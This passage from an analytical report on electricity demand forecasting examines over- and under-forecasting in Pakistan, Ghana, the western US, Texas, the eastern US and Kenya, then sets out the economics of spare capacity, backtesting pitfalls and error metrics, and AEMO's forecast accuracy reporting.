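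Some of the low demand is involuntary. Pakistan deliberately cuts off circuits where theft is high and few customers pay, and the plan puts the energy withheld there at about 18 TWh a year. The low case excludes this demand. Supplying it would use some of the surplus but bring in little money unless more customers paid.

### How much of Pakistan's problem is a forecasting problem

The payments Pakistan owes today come from contracts older than the 2025–35 forecast, so that forecast did not cause them. A better model might not have prevented those payments. From fiscal 2014 to 2022, generation on the main system grew by an average of 5.3 percent a year. Extending that trend would have produced a forecast 24 percent too high by fiscal 2024. A neural network trained on the same nine annual totals would have had no example of an economic crisis followed by a solar boom.

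Better data on solar would have helped more. The planners used the volume of imported panels to project net metering, but official statistics largely missed the growth of distributed solar, according to the study described by TaiyangNews. A model that estimated the total number of panels from import records or satellite images could have shown earlier that midday demand was moving off the grid. The planners would still have had to assume how many more people would buy panels.

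For new projects, political choices seem to cost more than the choice of growth rate. Moving from the low to the high demand case adds $4.1 billion to the plan's cost. When the planners let the optimiser choose projects freely, apparently for the low case, the plan cost $39.1 billion, $8 billion less than the reference plan. The reference plan includes policy interventions and other constraints, and has about 5,100 MW more hydropower. The planners exempted the 4,500 MW Diamer Bhasha dam from the least-cost rule, so even an accurate demand model could not have removed it.

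The government announced potential savings of Rs 4,743 billion from dropping or rescheduling some projects, according to *The flawed economics of the IGCEP*, a commentary from the Pakistani policy institute SDPI. The commentary argues that the plan still focuses on adding the right plants, when Pakistan's larger problems are idle plants, unaffordable power and weak demand from industry and business.

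### Ghana's shortage and surplus

Ghana's surplus grew out of a power shortage. In August 2012, a tanker's anchor damaged the pipeline that brings Nigerian gas to Ghana. *Structural reform and the politics of electricity crises in Ghana* (Dye, 2020) describes the four years of power cuts that followed. Drought made the cuts worse, but the main problem was that Ghana could not afford enough fuel for its power stations, which had enough capacity to meet demand. The government financed only three of the six cargoes of crude oil that the state generating company requested.

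The government responded by ordering more power stations, arranging 43 contracts with power producers between 2014 and 2016. A new power ministry ran the process and excluded the energy regulator, the grid company and the distribution utility, although the utility signed the contracts and would have to pay. Such contracts typically required the utility to pay for 90 percent of the power a plant made available, even if the utility took none.

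Ghana's technical agencies had forecast demand well. The state generating company and the grid company expected it to approach 3,000 MW by 2020, and it reached about 3,115 MW. The ministry instead pursued a 5,000 MW capacity target that the government had set in 2010. The country had that much capacity by 2017, about twice its demand in 2018.

In 2018 Ghana paid $680 million for roughly 1,900 MW of spare capacity, or about $360,000 per megawatt. The total was about 1 percent of Ghana's GDP, which exceeded $60 billion that year, rather than the 4 to 5 percent Dye gives. The government had hoped to export the surplus, but Ghana's high prices deterred buyers, and its neighbours, which remembered earlier supply cuts, were building their own plants.

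Ghana's electricity tariffs did not rise enough to cover the cost. In 2019 the price would have had to be about 40 cents per kWh to cover it, but households paid 18. The shortfall accumulated as debt, and by July 2020 Ghana reportedly owed private power producers $1.4 billion in unpaid bills.

The inflated 5,000 MW target also affected gas purchases. State bodies signed take-or-pay contracts for 640 million cubic feet of gas a day when demand was 250 million, partly because they expected to supply all those power stations. The country had thus committed to paying for unused fuel as well as unused plants.

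Dye does not mention machine learning. A more accurate demand model would have changed little, because the government already had good forecasts and overrode them. Simply comparing the capacity of available plants with their actual output could have been more useful in 2014, since it would have shown that Ghana needed fuel more than power stations. But an election was approaching, and building power stations may have looked more convincing to voters than paying for fuel.

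### Twelve utilities in the western United States

Overestimates are also common among utilities with long records and experienced forecasters. Carvallo and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared the forecasts in twelve large western utilities' plans from 2003 to 2007 with actual demand up to 2014. The utilities served about a third of customers in the western grid. The study left out California's three large investor-owned utilities, which plan under different rules.

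Eleven of the twelve utilities overestimated the growth in annual energy demand. They had forecast growth of between 0.6 and 2.6 percent a year, but actual growth averaged close to zero. Over the whole period, the combined energy forecasts were 7.5 percent higher than actual demand, and individual utilities' forecasts ranged from 2 percent too low to 19 percent too high. Eight of the eleven forecasts of growth in peak demand were too high, two were too low and one was right.

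The recession of 2008 explains much of the error, but the utilities were also slow to correct their forecasts. In 2005 Avista, a utility based in Washington state, forecast that demand would grow by 2.35 percent a year until 2014, but it fell slightly. In 2011 Avista forecast growth of 1.62 percent a year for the next three years, but demand fell by 1.11 percent a year. Most of the utilities kept expecting a quick economic recovery. Many had also started buying their economic forecasts from the same company, so their errors were probably correlated.

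The utilities' forecast ranges were also too narrow. Nine utilities published a low case for energy, and at seven of those, actual average growth was below it.

The forecasting methods were mostly regressions and models of appliance use, with no tree models or neural networks. Carvallo and colleagues rated the methods' complexity by the number of variables and the techniques used. Grouping the energy errors by these ratings gives the following averages. Portland General Electric, which had the largest error, is missing because its plan did not describe its method.

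| Complexity of method | Utilities | Average size of error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 7% | −2% to 12% |
| Medium | 5 | 10% | 5% to 17% |
| High | 3 | 4% | 1% to 6% |

The most complex methods did best, but the moderately complex ones did worse than the simple ones. With so few utilities, this order could easily be due to chance. Utilities that sold more to industry also tended to have larger errors, because factory openings and closures are hard to predict. Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues (2018) call complexity and accuracy only "mildly correlated" in a later version of the study, *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning*, and name overestimated economic growth as a key cause of the errors.

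### Why better forecasts may not change what utilities buy

The Berkeley researchers also compared the forecasts with what the utilities bought. Counting only capacity available at the peak, the utilities planned to add about 12 GW by 2014 and acquired about 11 GW. From 2007 to 2014 alone they acquired more than 8 GW, while their combined peak demand grew by less than 1 GW. The retirement of about 2.5 GW of old plants accounts for roughly a third of the difference.

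Total purchases therefore stayed close to the original plans and hardly responded to actual demand. Many of the utilities had tested a low-demand case, and several found that it changed the capacity they needed by 20 to 40 percent. But Carvallo and colleagues saw little sign that the utilities acted on these results when demand fell. Some may have feared that demand would rebound quickly, and renewable energy targets may have required purchases regardless of demand.

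A follow-up study, *Exploring the relationship between planning and procurement in Western U.S. electric utilities*, found that utilities made only limited use of planning information, including forecasts, when buying, and relied heavily on the most recent information instead. This seems to conflict with the first result, since recent information should have led them to buy less. The totals may hide the adjustments, because individual utilities often bought different kinds of plant from those they had planned.

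After retirements, roughly 5 GW of the extra capacity remains, and even a perfect machine learning forecast could not have prevented more than that. Some of it probably had other causes, and preventing the rest would have required predicting the recession and the slow recovery.

A learned model might more realistically have detected by 2010 that growth had stopped. But several utilities had lowered their forecasts by then and still bought according to their old plans. An earlier warning saves money only if the utility can act on it, for example through contracts it can postpone or a rule that delays a plant when demand falls below a set level. Utah's regulator requires PacifiCorp to publish plans for how it would change its purchases if demand or other conditions differed from the forecast. Carvallo and colleagues describe this as one of the few examples they found.

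## What forecasts that are too low cost, and how the two compare

If a planner overestimates demand, customers pay for the surplus every year. An underestimate may cause no losses for years, until a very hot or cold day when the grid cannot supply everyone. The losses then come within hours or days, and mostly affect the customers whose power the operator cuts.

### From a low forecast to a power cut

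Suppose a grid has a peak demand of 10 GW and the planner aims for 15 percent more capacity than the forecast peak. The planner expects demand to grow 2 percent a year, but it grows 4 percent.

| Year | Forecast peak (GW) | Capacity (GW) | Actual peak (GW) | Actual reserve margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 11.5 | 10.0 | 15% |
| 3 | 10.6 | 12.2 | 11.2 | 8% |
| 5 | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 | 4% |
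| 8 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 13.7 | −2% |

If the planner notices in year three that the forecast was too low and orders a power station that takes five years to build, the station will open in year eight. Power cuts could begin well before then, because a 4 percent margin of spare capacity is too thin to cover ordinary breakdowns. In the meantime, the utility can import power, rent generators or pay factories to use less, usually at a high price.

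Later forecasts give a utility some chance to correct the error. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, uses a long-term forecast to plan its power stations, a seasonal one to decide how much power to trade, and a ten-day one to schedule plants (TVA, 2023). A utility that has built too little can still buy power before the winter if its neighbours have some to sell.

When supply runs short, the operator typically first calls on customers who have agreed to reduce their use, appeals to the public and may lower the voltage slightly. After that, local companies disconnect whole circuits, each supplying a district. Hospitals and police stations normally keep their power, as do homes on the same circuits. Other rules can also decide who loses power first. Pakistan, for instance, cuts power to circuits with high theft, so neighbours who pay for their electricity lose it too.

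Companies try to rotate the cuts, but this works only if the shortage is small. In Texas, at least 25 percent of load must be reserved for automatic disconnection if the grid starts to collapse. If another 20 percent supplies critical sites, only 55 percent is available for rotation. A 5 percent cut would then leave each district in the rotation without power for about one hour in eleven, and a 28 percent cut for about half the time.

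### Texas, February 2021

In February 2021, extreme cold during Winter Storm Uri caused the largest controlled power cuts in US history. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the official inquiry by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets grid reliability standards (NERC), gives these figures for the Texas grid operator, ERCOT.

| | MW |
|---|---|
| Forecast winter peak, normal weather | 57,699 |
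| Forecast winter peak, extreme weather (10% POE) | 67,208 |
| Highest load served, 14 February | 69,871 |
| Estimated peak without cuts, 15 February | 76,819 |

The normal seasonal forecast was 25 percent below the estimated demand, and the extreme one was 13 percent below it. The short-term forecast was 9 percent too low five days ahead, but its error was only 0.05 percent by the day before. The control room therefore knew almost exactly how much power Texans would want, but it could not supply that much.

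The seasonal forecasts were too low because they relied on peaks from past winters, most of them mild. On very cold days, many southern homes switch on electric resistance heating, which uses far more power, and those winters had few such days. A machine-learned model trained on the same winters would probably have made a similar mistake. The Houston area had been colder before, in the winter of 1989, which remains its coldest on record. A planner could have estimated how today's homes would respond to those temperatures, as TVA does with weather records going back to 1960.

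Even so, plant failures mattered more than the forecast. ERCOT expected to have 82,513 MW of capacity, about 5,700 MW more than the estimated peak. Its extreme scenario allowed for outages of 13,953 MW, but an average of 34,000 MW was unavailable for more than two days. The difference is about 20,000 MW, which is also the size of the largest power cut.

A better forecast could have helped only if somebody had acted on it. Suppose companies had built another 9,600 MW of capacity to close the gap between the extreme forecast and the estimated demand. If the new plants had failed at the same rate as the existing ones, about 5,700 MW would have run, and the largest cut would have been roughly 14,000 MW instead of 20,000 MW.

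ERCOT had also tested its risks separately. One scenario combined extreme demand with extreme outages and left 1,352 MW to spare, and another assumed very little wind. FERC and NERC calculated that combining all three would have shown a deficit of 3,927 MW. ERCOT could therefore have foreseen a shortage from risks it had already identified, although the real shortage was five times as large.

Frozen equipment was the main cause of the plant failures, and a lack of gas came second. Of the generating units that failed, 81 percent did so at temperatures above their stated design limit. After a similar event in 2011, investigators had recommended better protection against cold.

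The power cuts then made the gas shortage worse, because most of the gas production and processing sites that the inquiry surveyed were not on the lists of customers protected from the cuts. But the problem started before the cuts, and by the time they began, 60 percent of the gas-fired units with fuel trouble had already failed or lost output because of it.

More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for up to four days. Estimates of the death toll range from over 200 to over 800.

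### The eastern United States, December 2022

Winter Storm Elliott hit the eastern United States just before Christmas 2022. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) examined 64 peak forecasts that eight grid operators made for 23 and 24 December, between one and four days ahead. Only eight of the forecasts were too high. The average error was 11.25 percent for 23 December and 8.51 percent for 24 December, while many operators normally aim for about 3 percent.

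The seasonal forecasts did better. TVA's actual peak of 33,425 MW fell between its winter forecasts of 30,295 MW for normal weather and 34,363 MW for extreme weather. PJM had forecast 136,867 MW for a normal winter. Its load on 23 December was about 136,000 MW, according to the American Public Power Association, but its forecast for that day was about 127,000 MW. A forecast made several days ahead was 14 percent too low, according to E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that’s ‘bigger than the weather’*. PJM therefore had a good planning forecast and a poor operating forecast, the reverse of ERCOT in 2021.

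In Chattanooga, Tennessee, the temperature fell from 9 °C to −14 °C, and heating systems that normally switch on and off had to run constantly. It was also a holiday weekend, when operators expect lower demand. Most operators had trained their models on only three years of load data, which included few or no similar days. Some later reran their models with the actual temperatures and still got the load wrong, so the weather forecast was only part of the problem.

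TVA's seasonal forecast used 24 regression models, one for each hour of the day, fitted to the previous three years. These are conventional models, but a neural network trained on the same three years would have had the same gap in its data.

PJM's average accuracy gave little warning, as its error in forecasting the daily peak exceeded its 3 percent target on just one day between 1 and 23 December. Silverstein, an expert quoted by S&P Global, calls the mean absolute percentage error "wholly inappropriate" for judging load forecasts because the size of the misses is what matters. The criticism is right when the aim is to prevent power cuts, but it goes a little far because average errors still affect everyday fuel costs.

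As in Texas, plant failures were the larger problem. At the worst moment, unplanned failures had taken 90,500 MW offline across the eastern grid. Six utilities cut power to customers at different times, by a total of more than 5,400 MW. TVA had allowed for 2,800 MW of unplanned outages but had lost nearly 6,000 MW by 8 a.m. on 23 December. Duke Energy's cuts affected about 500,000 customers in the Carolinas, according to Maryland Matters' *A year after devastating winter storm, power plant problems ‘still likely’*.

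Two utilities, Santee Cooper in South Carolina and LG&E/KU in Kentucky, had added a margin to their forecasts in case of error. They had the lowest errors for 24 December, yet both had to cut off customers during the storm. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) attributes the LG&E/KU cuts to plant outages, curtailed imports and the loss of reserves that the utility normally shares with its neighbours. Those neighbours were also short of power, so the imports that usually compensate for a low forecast were not available.

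The forecast errors and the fuel failures were probably connected. Many gas-fired plants had not arranged fuel in advance, and by the time operators called on them, there was none to buy. Higher forecasts several days earlier would have given operators a reason to call on those plants sooner. It is unclear how much lost generation this would have prevented, because gas production was also falling.

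### Kenya's surplus on paper

Before the 2021 storm, ERCOT's published reserve margin was 49.8 percent, against a target of 13.8 percent. A margin that high can reassure planners even if much of the capacity will not be available when they need it.

Energy for Growth Hub's *The Illusion of “Excess Capacity” in Kenya* (2024) describes a similar problem in Kenya, one of several African countries that have reported more generating capacity than they need. Kenya barely has enough reserves to meet its peak when only firm capacity is counted, meaning plants that can respond when called on. In 2022, wind made up 14 percent of its capacity and solar 6 percent. Solar panels produce almost nothing in the evening, when demand peaks, and a single wind farm accounts for about a tenth of all capacity.

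A made-up grid with the same shares of wind and solar shows how a surplus can disappear.

| | MW |
|---|---|
| Total capacity | 3,000 |
| Solar, after dark | −180 |
| Wind, on a calm evening | −380 |
| Hydropower, in a dry year | −200 |
| Plants under repair | −100 |
| Usable capacity | 2,140 |
| Evening peak | 2,100 |

Total capacity exceeds the peak by a reserve margin of 43 percent, but the usable margin is only 2 percent. If demand is 3 percent above the forecast, the operator has to cut off customers. A planner who looked only at the 43 percent figure might conclude that the forecast could safely be 20 percent too low.

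More power stations would not solve all of Kenya's reliability problems, because transmission failures caused five of its eight major blackouts in the previous decade. The country can also have too much power at midday and too little in the evening, so both sides in the argument over excess capacity may be partly right.

### Why low forecasts are hard to find in the records

A surplus is easy to detect, because anyone can compare a plant's capacity with its output. During a long shortage, the error in the forecast is harder to detect, because meters do not record unmet demand. Shortages also have other causes, such as the breakdowns behind most of South Africa's power cuts.

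PJM partly blames growing data-centre load for its two recent auction shortfalls. So far the shortage is of planned reserves, not electricity, and it is too early to say how much too low the older forecasts were.

### How much spare capacity is worth paying for

Suppose a planner has to decide whether to add one more megawatt. If demand turns out too low to need it, the planner has wasted c_idle, the cost of an idle megawatt. If demand is high enough to need it and it is missing, the net loss is c_short, which is what customers lose minus what the megawatt would have cost. Let F be the chance that existing capacity covers demand. Adding capacity is worthwhile until the two expected losses are equal:

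(1 − F) × c_short = F × c_idle

F = c_short ÷ (c_short + c_idle)

For example, a megawatt of capacity might cost $200,000 a year. If demand is high, a missing megawatt means 80 hours of cuts a year. At a value of lost load of $10,000 per MWh, customers lose $800,000. Subtracting the $200,000 saved by not building the megawatt gives a c_short of $600,000. The planner should build until the chance of covering demand is 600,000 ÷ 800,000, or 75 percent.

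If the forecast peak is 10,000 MW and its error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500 MW, that means building about 10,340 MW. If a missing megawatt would cause 200 hours of cuts instead of 80, the target rises to 90 percent and the capacity to about 10,640 MW.

It can therefore be best to plan for demand well above the most likely level, which is a good reason to use a probabilistic forecast. The forecaster should leave this margin to the planner, because if both add one, customers pay for two margins against the same risk.

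Reliability standards apply the same reasoning to hours of shortage. An extra megawatt is worth its cost as long as the shortages it prevents are worth more. The acceptable number of hours a year is:

annual cost of a megawatt ÷ value of lost load = 50,000 ÷ 17,000 ≈ 3 hours

This assumes a cheap peaking plant costing $50,000 per MW-year and a value of lost load of $17,000 per MWh. The two rules agree. In the earlier example, a 25 percent chance of 80 hours averages 20 hours a year, which equals $200,000 divided by $10,000.

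The common American target of one day with shortages in ten years is much stricter. If that day includes five hours of cuts, the average is half an hour a year. With the same peaking plant, the target makes sense only if the value of lost load is $100,000 per MWh.

Such a high value may be reasonable for long cuts in dangerous weather. In the Elliott inquiry, FERC and NERC cite an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that the 2021 storm cost Texas between $80 billion and $130 billion. The cuts ranged from about 10,000 to 20,000 MW and lasted about 70 hours, so customers missed at most 1.4 million MWh. Even the lower estimate comes to about $57,000 per MWh. Some of the damage would have happened without power cuts, so this is only a rough measure of the value of lost load. Still, it suggests that $10,000 or $17,000 could be far too low for a multi-day cut in freezing weather.

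Counting hours also doesn't measure how large a shortage is. If three hours of shortage are allowed each year, a 70-hour shortage uses up more than 23 years' allowance, whether the operator cuts off 200 MW or 20,000 MW.

### The two errors on 1,000 MW

If a forecast leads to 1,000 MW of unnecessary capacity at $200,000 per MW-year, five years of surplus cost:

1,000 × $200,000 × 5 = $1 billion

If the forecast is too low and the grid is 1,000 MW short, the losses reach the same sum after 100 hours at $10,000 per MWh:

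1,000 × $10,000 × 100 = $1 billion

One hundred hours over five years is 20 hours a year, or about 0.2 percent of the time. A shortage on only a few cold mornings may therefore cost less than the surplus, while two-hour cuts every evening would cost more than $1 billion in under two months. The break-even point depends heavily on both prices.

| Value of lost load ($ per MWh) | Hours of shortage equal to five years of surplus at $50,000 per MW-year | At $200,000 per MW-year |
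|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 125 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 100 |
| 17,000 | 15 | 59 |

A low value of lost load makes shortages look cheap. If planners estimate it from what customers can afford to pay, poor districts get a low value, and the calculation will favour cutting them off first. The estimate is therefore partly a judgement about how much weight to give each group's losses.

### Duration, reversibility and who pays

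Planning forecasts and operating forecasts also differ in how long their errors last.

| | Planning forecast too high | Planning forecast too low | Operating forecast too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the damage lasts | Until demand catches up or contracts end, sometimes decades | Until new supply opens, often three to seven years | Hours or days |
| When people notice | Within a few years, as plants stand idle | At the first severe peak, perhaps years later | Within a day |
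| What can reverse it | Growth in demand, exports or new contract terms | New capacity, though not for past losses | The next forecast, though not for past losses |
| Who pays | Customers or taxpayers in general | Mostly those who lose power | Mostly those who lose power |

When a forecast is too high, the cost is shared among so many households that each may barely notice it. Forecasts that are too low harm fewer people but harm them more severely, and some may die. Officials also have more reason to fear blame for a blackout than for a slightly higher tariff, which may be one reason why planners so often err on the high side.

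A shortage can also lead to a surplus, as it did in Ghana. A planner who has just lived through a shortage should therefore be especially careful with long contracts.

The time it takes to build new supply can change which error costs more. Suppose a grid is 1,000 MW short for 80 hours a year, which costs $800 million a year at $10,000 per MWh. If new plants take six years to build, the shortage costs $4.8 billion, more than the $4 billion cost of a 1,000 MW surplus under a 20-year contract. If the utility can add capacity in two years, the shortage costs only $1.6 billion, so the utility risks less money by waiting for better evidence of demand.

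Demand growth matters too, because fast growth soon uses up surplus capacity. A country where demand is growing fast and power stations take many years to build therefore has good reason to plan for more than its central forecast. A country with slow growth that can add capacity quickly should usually wait before building more.

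## Testing a forecast before a plan depends on it

The amount of spare capacity worth building depends on how wrong the demand forecast is likely to be, and planners have to estimate that error years before demand is known. They usually estimate it with a backtest, in which a model forecasts past periods using only what was known beforehand. A backtest can easily make a model look better than it is, and even a careful one contains few ten-year forecasts.

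### How to run a backtest

Suppose a ministry has annual demand records from 2000 to 2025 and wants to test a ten-year forecast. It starts from the end of 2009 and works forward:

1. Freeze the data. Collect only what existed at the end of 2009, including economic statistics as first published and the income and population forecasts of the time.
2. Fit the model and choose its settings with those data alone.
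3. Forecast each year from 2010 to 2019 and store the results.
4. Move to the end of 2010, add the new data, refit the model and forecast again.
5. Repeat until the records run out, then group the errors by how many years ahead each forecast was.

If no income forecasts from 2009 survive, the ministry can use a fixed rule instead, such as the average growth of the previous ten years, and apply it at every date.

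These records allow 16 forecasts one year ahead, 12 five years ahead and only 7 ten years ahead. All the ten-year forecasts span 2016 to 2019, so one unusual event in that period would affect every one.

Gulaydin and Mourshed ran a short rolling backtest of this kind on Turkey's 81 provinces, with one test covering 2020–21 and another covering 2022–23. Each model produced 324 annual errors, but these came from only four years of national history, two of them disrupted by the pandemic. The results are reasonable evidence that the random forest was more accurate than the linear regression over two years, but they provide little evidence about accuracy over ten years. The forest would probably be at a greater disadvantage over that longer period as demand grows, because it cannot forecast above its training range.

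### Two leaks that flatter a model

A backtest leaks if the model receives information that a forecaster would not have had at the time. The most common leak is probably using actual weather or income instead of forecasts.

If a grid's load rises by 1 GW per degree, a typical weather forecast error of 2 degrees causes a typical load error of 2 GW. Suppose the load model also has a typical error of 1 GW when given the correct temperature. If the two errors are independent, the typical error in real use is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 GW. A test with recorded temperatures would show only the model's 1 GW error, less than half the error in real use.

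In long-term forecasts, income matters more. Suppose demand rises by 0.8 percent for every 1 percent of income growth, and the model has learned this exactly. If economists expect income to grow by 4 percent a year and it grows by 2, the demand forecast will be about 17 percent too high after ten years. A backtest that used actual income instead of the income forecast would show no error.

Actual inputs are still useful for finding out why a forecast failed. The ministry can run the model once with the expected inputs and once with the actual ones. The difference between the two runs is the error due to the inputs, and the rest of the forecast's error comes from the model. AEMO's *Forecast Accuracy Report Methodology* (2024) includes a similar comparison between the forecast of maximum demand and a later "hindcast".

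The second leak comes from splitting hourly data at random. If a modeller shuffles ten years of hourly readings and sets aside a fifth for testing, 96 percent of the test hours will have at least one neighbouring hour in the training data. If load was 48 GW at 3 p.m. and 50 GW at 5 p.m., a flexible model with the date and hour as inputs can predict about 49 GW for 4 p.m. without having learned how load responds to heat. It can't do this for an hour in 2036, because the training data has no readings from the hours around it.

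Modellers can avoid this by holding back whole later periods for testing, as *DemandCast* did with the last year in each region. They should also keep one final period that they test on only once, because if they try forty versions of a model on the same test years and report the best result, that result will partly reflect luck.

### Why an average error hides the peak

Suppose a model forecasts every hour of the year perfectly except the 20 with the highest load, where it is 10 percent too low. Its annual MAPE is:

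20 × 10% ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.02%

On a grid with a 50 GW peak, the forecast is 5 GW too low when capacity matters most, but this error barely affects the annual average.

Errors also tend to be larger in those hours. WattClarity's *The long-term trend of forecast errors for daily peak demand in QLD* examined seven summers in Queensland and found that the largest errors tended to fall on the days with the highest peaks. This was true even though these were operating forecasts, made shortly before the day, when the forecasters had a good idea of the weather.

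MAPE gives too much weight to errors when grid demand is very low, because it divides each error by actual demand. *Mild winter and abundant rooftop solar sends grid demand to record lows* (Vorrath and Hannam, 2026) reports that rooftop solar pushed grid demand in one Australian state down to 2 MW in 2026. If demand stayed there for an hour, a forecast that was wrong by 50 MW would have an error of 2,500%. That hour would add 0.29 percentage points to the annual MAPE, about twelve times as much as the 20 badly missed peak hours.

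Published accuracy figures may already reflect this effect. *The National Electricity Market Reliability & Security Report FY2025* (2026), by AEMC, the commission that makes Australia's electricity market rules, found that the MAPE of load forecasts up to 24 hours ahead rose in every region in 2024–25. It describes forecast accuracy as increasingly sensitive to low-demand periods and rooftop solar. It also cites forecasts that minimum demand will fall below zero in Victoria around 2028 and in New South Wales around 2034. MAPE cannot be calculated if demand is exactly zero in any period it covers.

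Dividing by average demand avoids the distortion, and the midday errors are still large. *Analysis of deviations in electricity demand forecasts* (Loh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a student project that AEMO supported, found midday errors of 15 to 25 percent of average demand in South Australia. So rooftop solar makes load harder to forecast, as well as making MAPE harder to interpret.

### Measures suited to planning

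A planner first needs to know whether forecasts run high or low, and how that changes with the horizon. Whoever backtests the model should therefore calculate bias separately for forecasts made one, five and ten years ahead. If forecasts are 1 percent too high one year ahead and 10 percent too high ten years ahead, an average would overstate the short-term bias and understate the long-term bias.

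Forecast errors also need to be reported separately for each season, because they can cancel over a year. Loh and colleagues found that the operator's forecasts tended to be too high in summer and too low in winter. A tendency to overestimate on ordinary summer days is compatible with WattClarity's finding for the hottest days.

Peak error is the forecast peak minus the actual peak, in megawatts, regardless of when each occurs. The planner should also record the hour of each peak. A forecast peak of 50 GW at 3 p.m. has no peak error if the actual peak is 50 GW at 8 p.m., but solar panels can help meet only the 3 p.m. peak.

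A probabilistic forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecaster said they would. Actual demand should exceed the 10% probability of exceedance (POE) level in about one case in ten and the 50% POE level in about half. A calibrated forecast can still have a range too wide to be useful for planning.

Pinball loss penalises both a badly placed level and an unnecessarily wide range. Let q be the forecast level, y actual demand and τ the probability that demand will be at or below q. The loss is:

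τ × (y − q) if demand is above the forecast level

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if demand is below it

For a 10% POE forecast, τ is 0.9. If the forecast is 50 GW and demand reaches 52 GW, the loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If demand is 48 GW, the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The loss per gigawatt is nine times as large when the forecast is too low, which favours a level that demand seldom exceeds. But the loss also grows if the forecast is far too high. A forecast of 60 GW would have a loss of 1.2 if demand were 48 GW, six times the loss from the 50 GW forecast.

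The average pinball loss over many cases is lowest when the forecaster reports the true 10% POE level. The backtester can calculate this loss for several levels, such as 90%, 50% and 10% POE, and compare models at each.

### Why annual peaks are hard to validate

A forecast of annual peak demand can be tested only once a year. Over ten years, demand should exceed a correct 10% POE forecast once on average, but the count can vary widely by chance. The table compares a correct forecast with one so low that demand has a 20 percent chance of exceeding it each year. It assumes that the years are independent.

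| Times exceeded in ten years | Correct forecast | Forecast that is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 35% | 11% |
| Once | 39% | 27% |
| Twice | 19% | 30% |
| Three or more | 7% | 32% |

If a regulator rejected every forecast that demand exceeded three or more times in ten years, it would wrongly reject the correct forecast about 7 percent of the time and accept the faulty one about two times in three. If demand never exceeds a forecast in ten years, the forecast may have been far too high, or the result may be due to chance.

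Cope, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) considered the difficulty of comparing a range of possible peaks with a single observed one in *Review of forecast accuracy metrics for the Australian Energy Market Operator*. Pooling regions provides more evidence. Five regions have 50 annual peaks in ten years, though these are not all independent because the same hot summer can affect several regions. Looking beyond the single highest hour also helps. AEMO's methodology includes checking its model against the 15 highest-demand days in New South Wales. This helps to show whether the model predicts demand accurately on hot days, but several of the 15 days may belong to the same heat wave, and it doesn't test forecasts of how many air conditioners people will own in ten years.

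### Australia's yearly forecast accuracy report

Few planning bodies publish their own errors as thoroughly as AEMO. According to its *Forecasting Accuracy Reporting*, the National Electricity Rules require AEMO to report at least once a year on the accuracy of its demand and supply forecasts and their inputs. AEMO must also list the improvements it will make to the next Electricity Statement of Opportunities, its ten-year outlook on whether supply will be adequate.

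The report separates the error in annual consumption into parts. AEMO compares the forecast and actual values of inputs such as weather, rooftop solar, network losses and large industrial loads, and works out how much each contributed. The part it cannot explain is the residual:

total error = errors traced to measured inputs + residual

AEMO's *Forecast Accuracy Report* (2024), which covers the forecasts made in 2023 for the following financial year, shows why it is useful to split a forecast's error into its components. Victoria had the most accurate consumption forecast of the five regions, but its forecast for large industrial loads was 20 percent too high. A large unexplained error in the other direction cancelled this out.

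In a made-up example, a forecast predicts that large factories will use 12 TWh and everyone else 30 TWh, but they actually use 10 and 32. The errors cancel, so the total of 42 TWh is right. But if the extra 2 TWh comes from households switching to electric heating, that error will keep growing, while the error for factories may not. A ten-year forecast from the same model would then be too low, and checking only the total would not have revealed the problem.

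Across the whole market, the residual grew from −0.4 percent of consumption to −3.3 percent in a year. A negative residual means that people used more than the forecast and its measured errors could explain. AEMO suggests electrification, energy efficiency and weather effects such as humidity as possible reasons. The increase is more worrying than any of the totals, because AEMO cannot correct an error whose cause it doesn't know.

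Four of the ten seasonal peaks fell outside the range between the 10% and 90% POE forecasts, which should contain eight of them on average. Queensland's summer peak was above the 10% POE forecast, which AEMO attributes largely to a hot, very humid El Niño summer. Tasmania's was well below the 90% POE forecast because the summer lacked cold weather. In winter, Victoria's peak was just above the 10% POE forecast and New South Wales's was just below the 90% POE forecast. Even with correct forecasts and independent peaks, four or more would fall outside the range about 12 percent of the time, so one year of results is weak evidence that the ranges are too narrow.

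Rooftop solar is a clearer case of bias. The 2023 forecasts underestimated its capacity in most regions because new systems were larger than expected. AEMO's *Forecast Accuracy Report* (2021) had also found more uptake than forecast. AEMO raised its solar forecasts in the 2024 outlook.

Planned maintenance is supposed to avoid periods of high demand, but in January and February 2024 it kept an average of about 1,000 MW out of service that would have taken more than ten days to bring back. A planner who counted that capacity as available would have overestimated reserves even with a perfect demand forecast.

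### Did the findings change the forecasts?

The 2024 report proposed separating data centres from other customers, and AEMO adopted this in its 2025 forecasting method. AEMO also planned to investigate the residual, for example by studying humidity in Queensland, and to update its assumptions about construction delays more often.

Other problems seem to persist between editions, partly because of timing. AEMO's *2023 forecasting improvement plan final report* already listed large industrial loads, electric cars and planned outages among ten priorities for 2024. The December 2024 report found errors in all three, but it assessed forecasts made in 2023, before that work could have had any effect. Changes from the 2024 report went into the 2025 outlook, which AEMO can assess only in late 2026. It therefore takes about two years to learn whether a correction worked, even for forecasts only one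 year ahead.

AEMO has since assessed its 2024 forecasts as well. Its *2025 Forecast Improvement Plan consultation* (2026) attributes the latest round of changes to gaps that the assessment found and to structural changes in the power system. The proposals include modelling generation from rooftop panels using their metered output, and studying customers' meter data for changes in behaviour. Both would address weaknesses that appeared in the earlier edition.

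### Criticism of the report's scope

AEMO commissioned outside reviews of its accuracy measures in 2019 and 2023. The second was the University of Adelaide's *Review of forecast accuracy metrics for the Australian Energy Market Operator* (2023), and AEMO updated its methodology in 2024. Reviewing the measures does not settle whether AEMO's forecast accuracy report covers the right components, and the most specific criticism since then concerns what the report omits.

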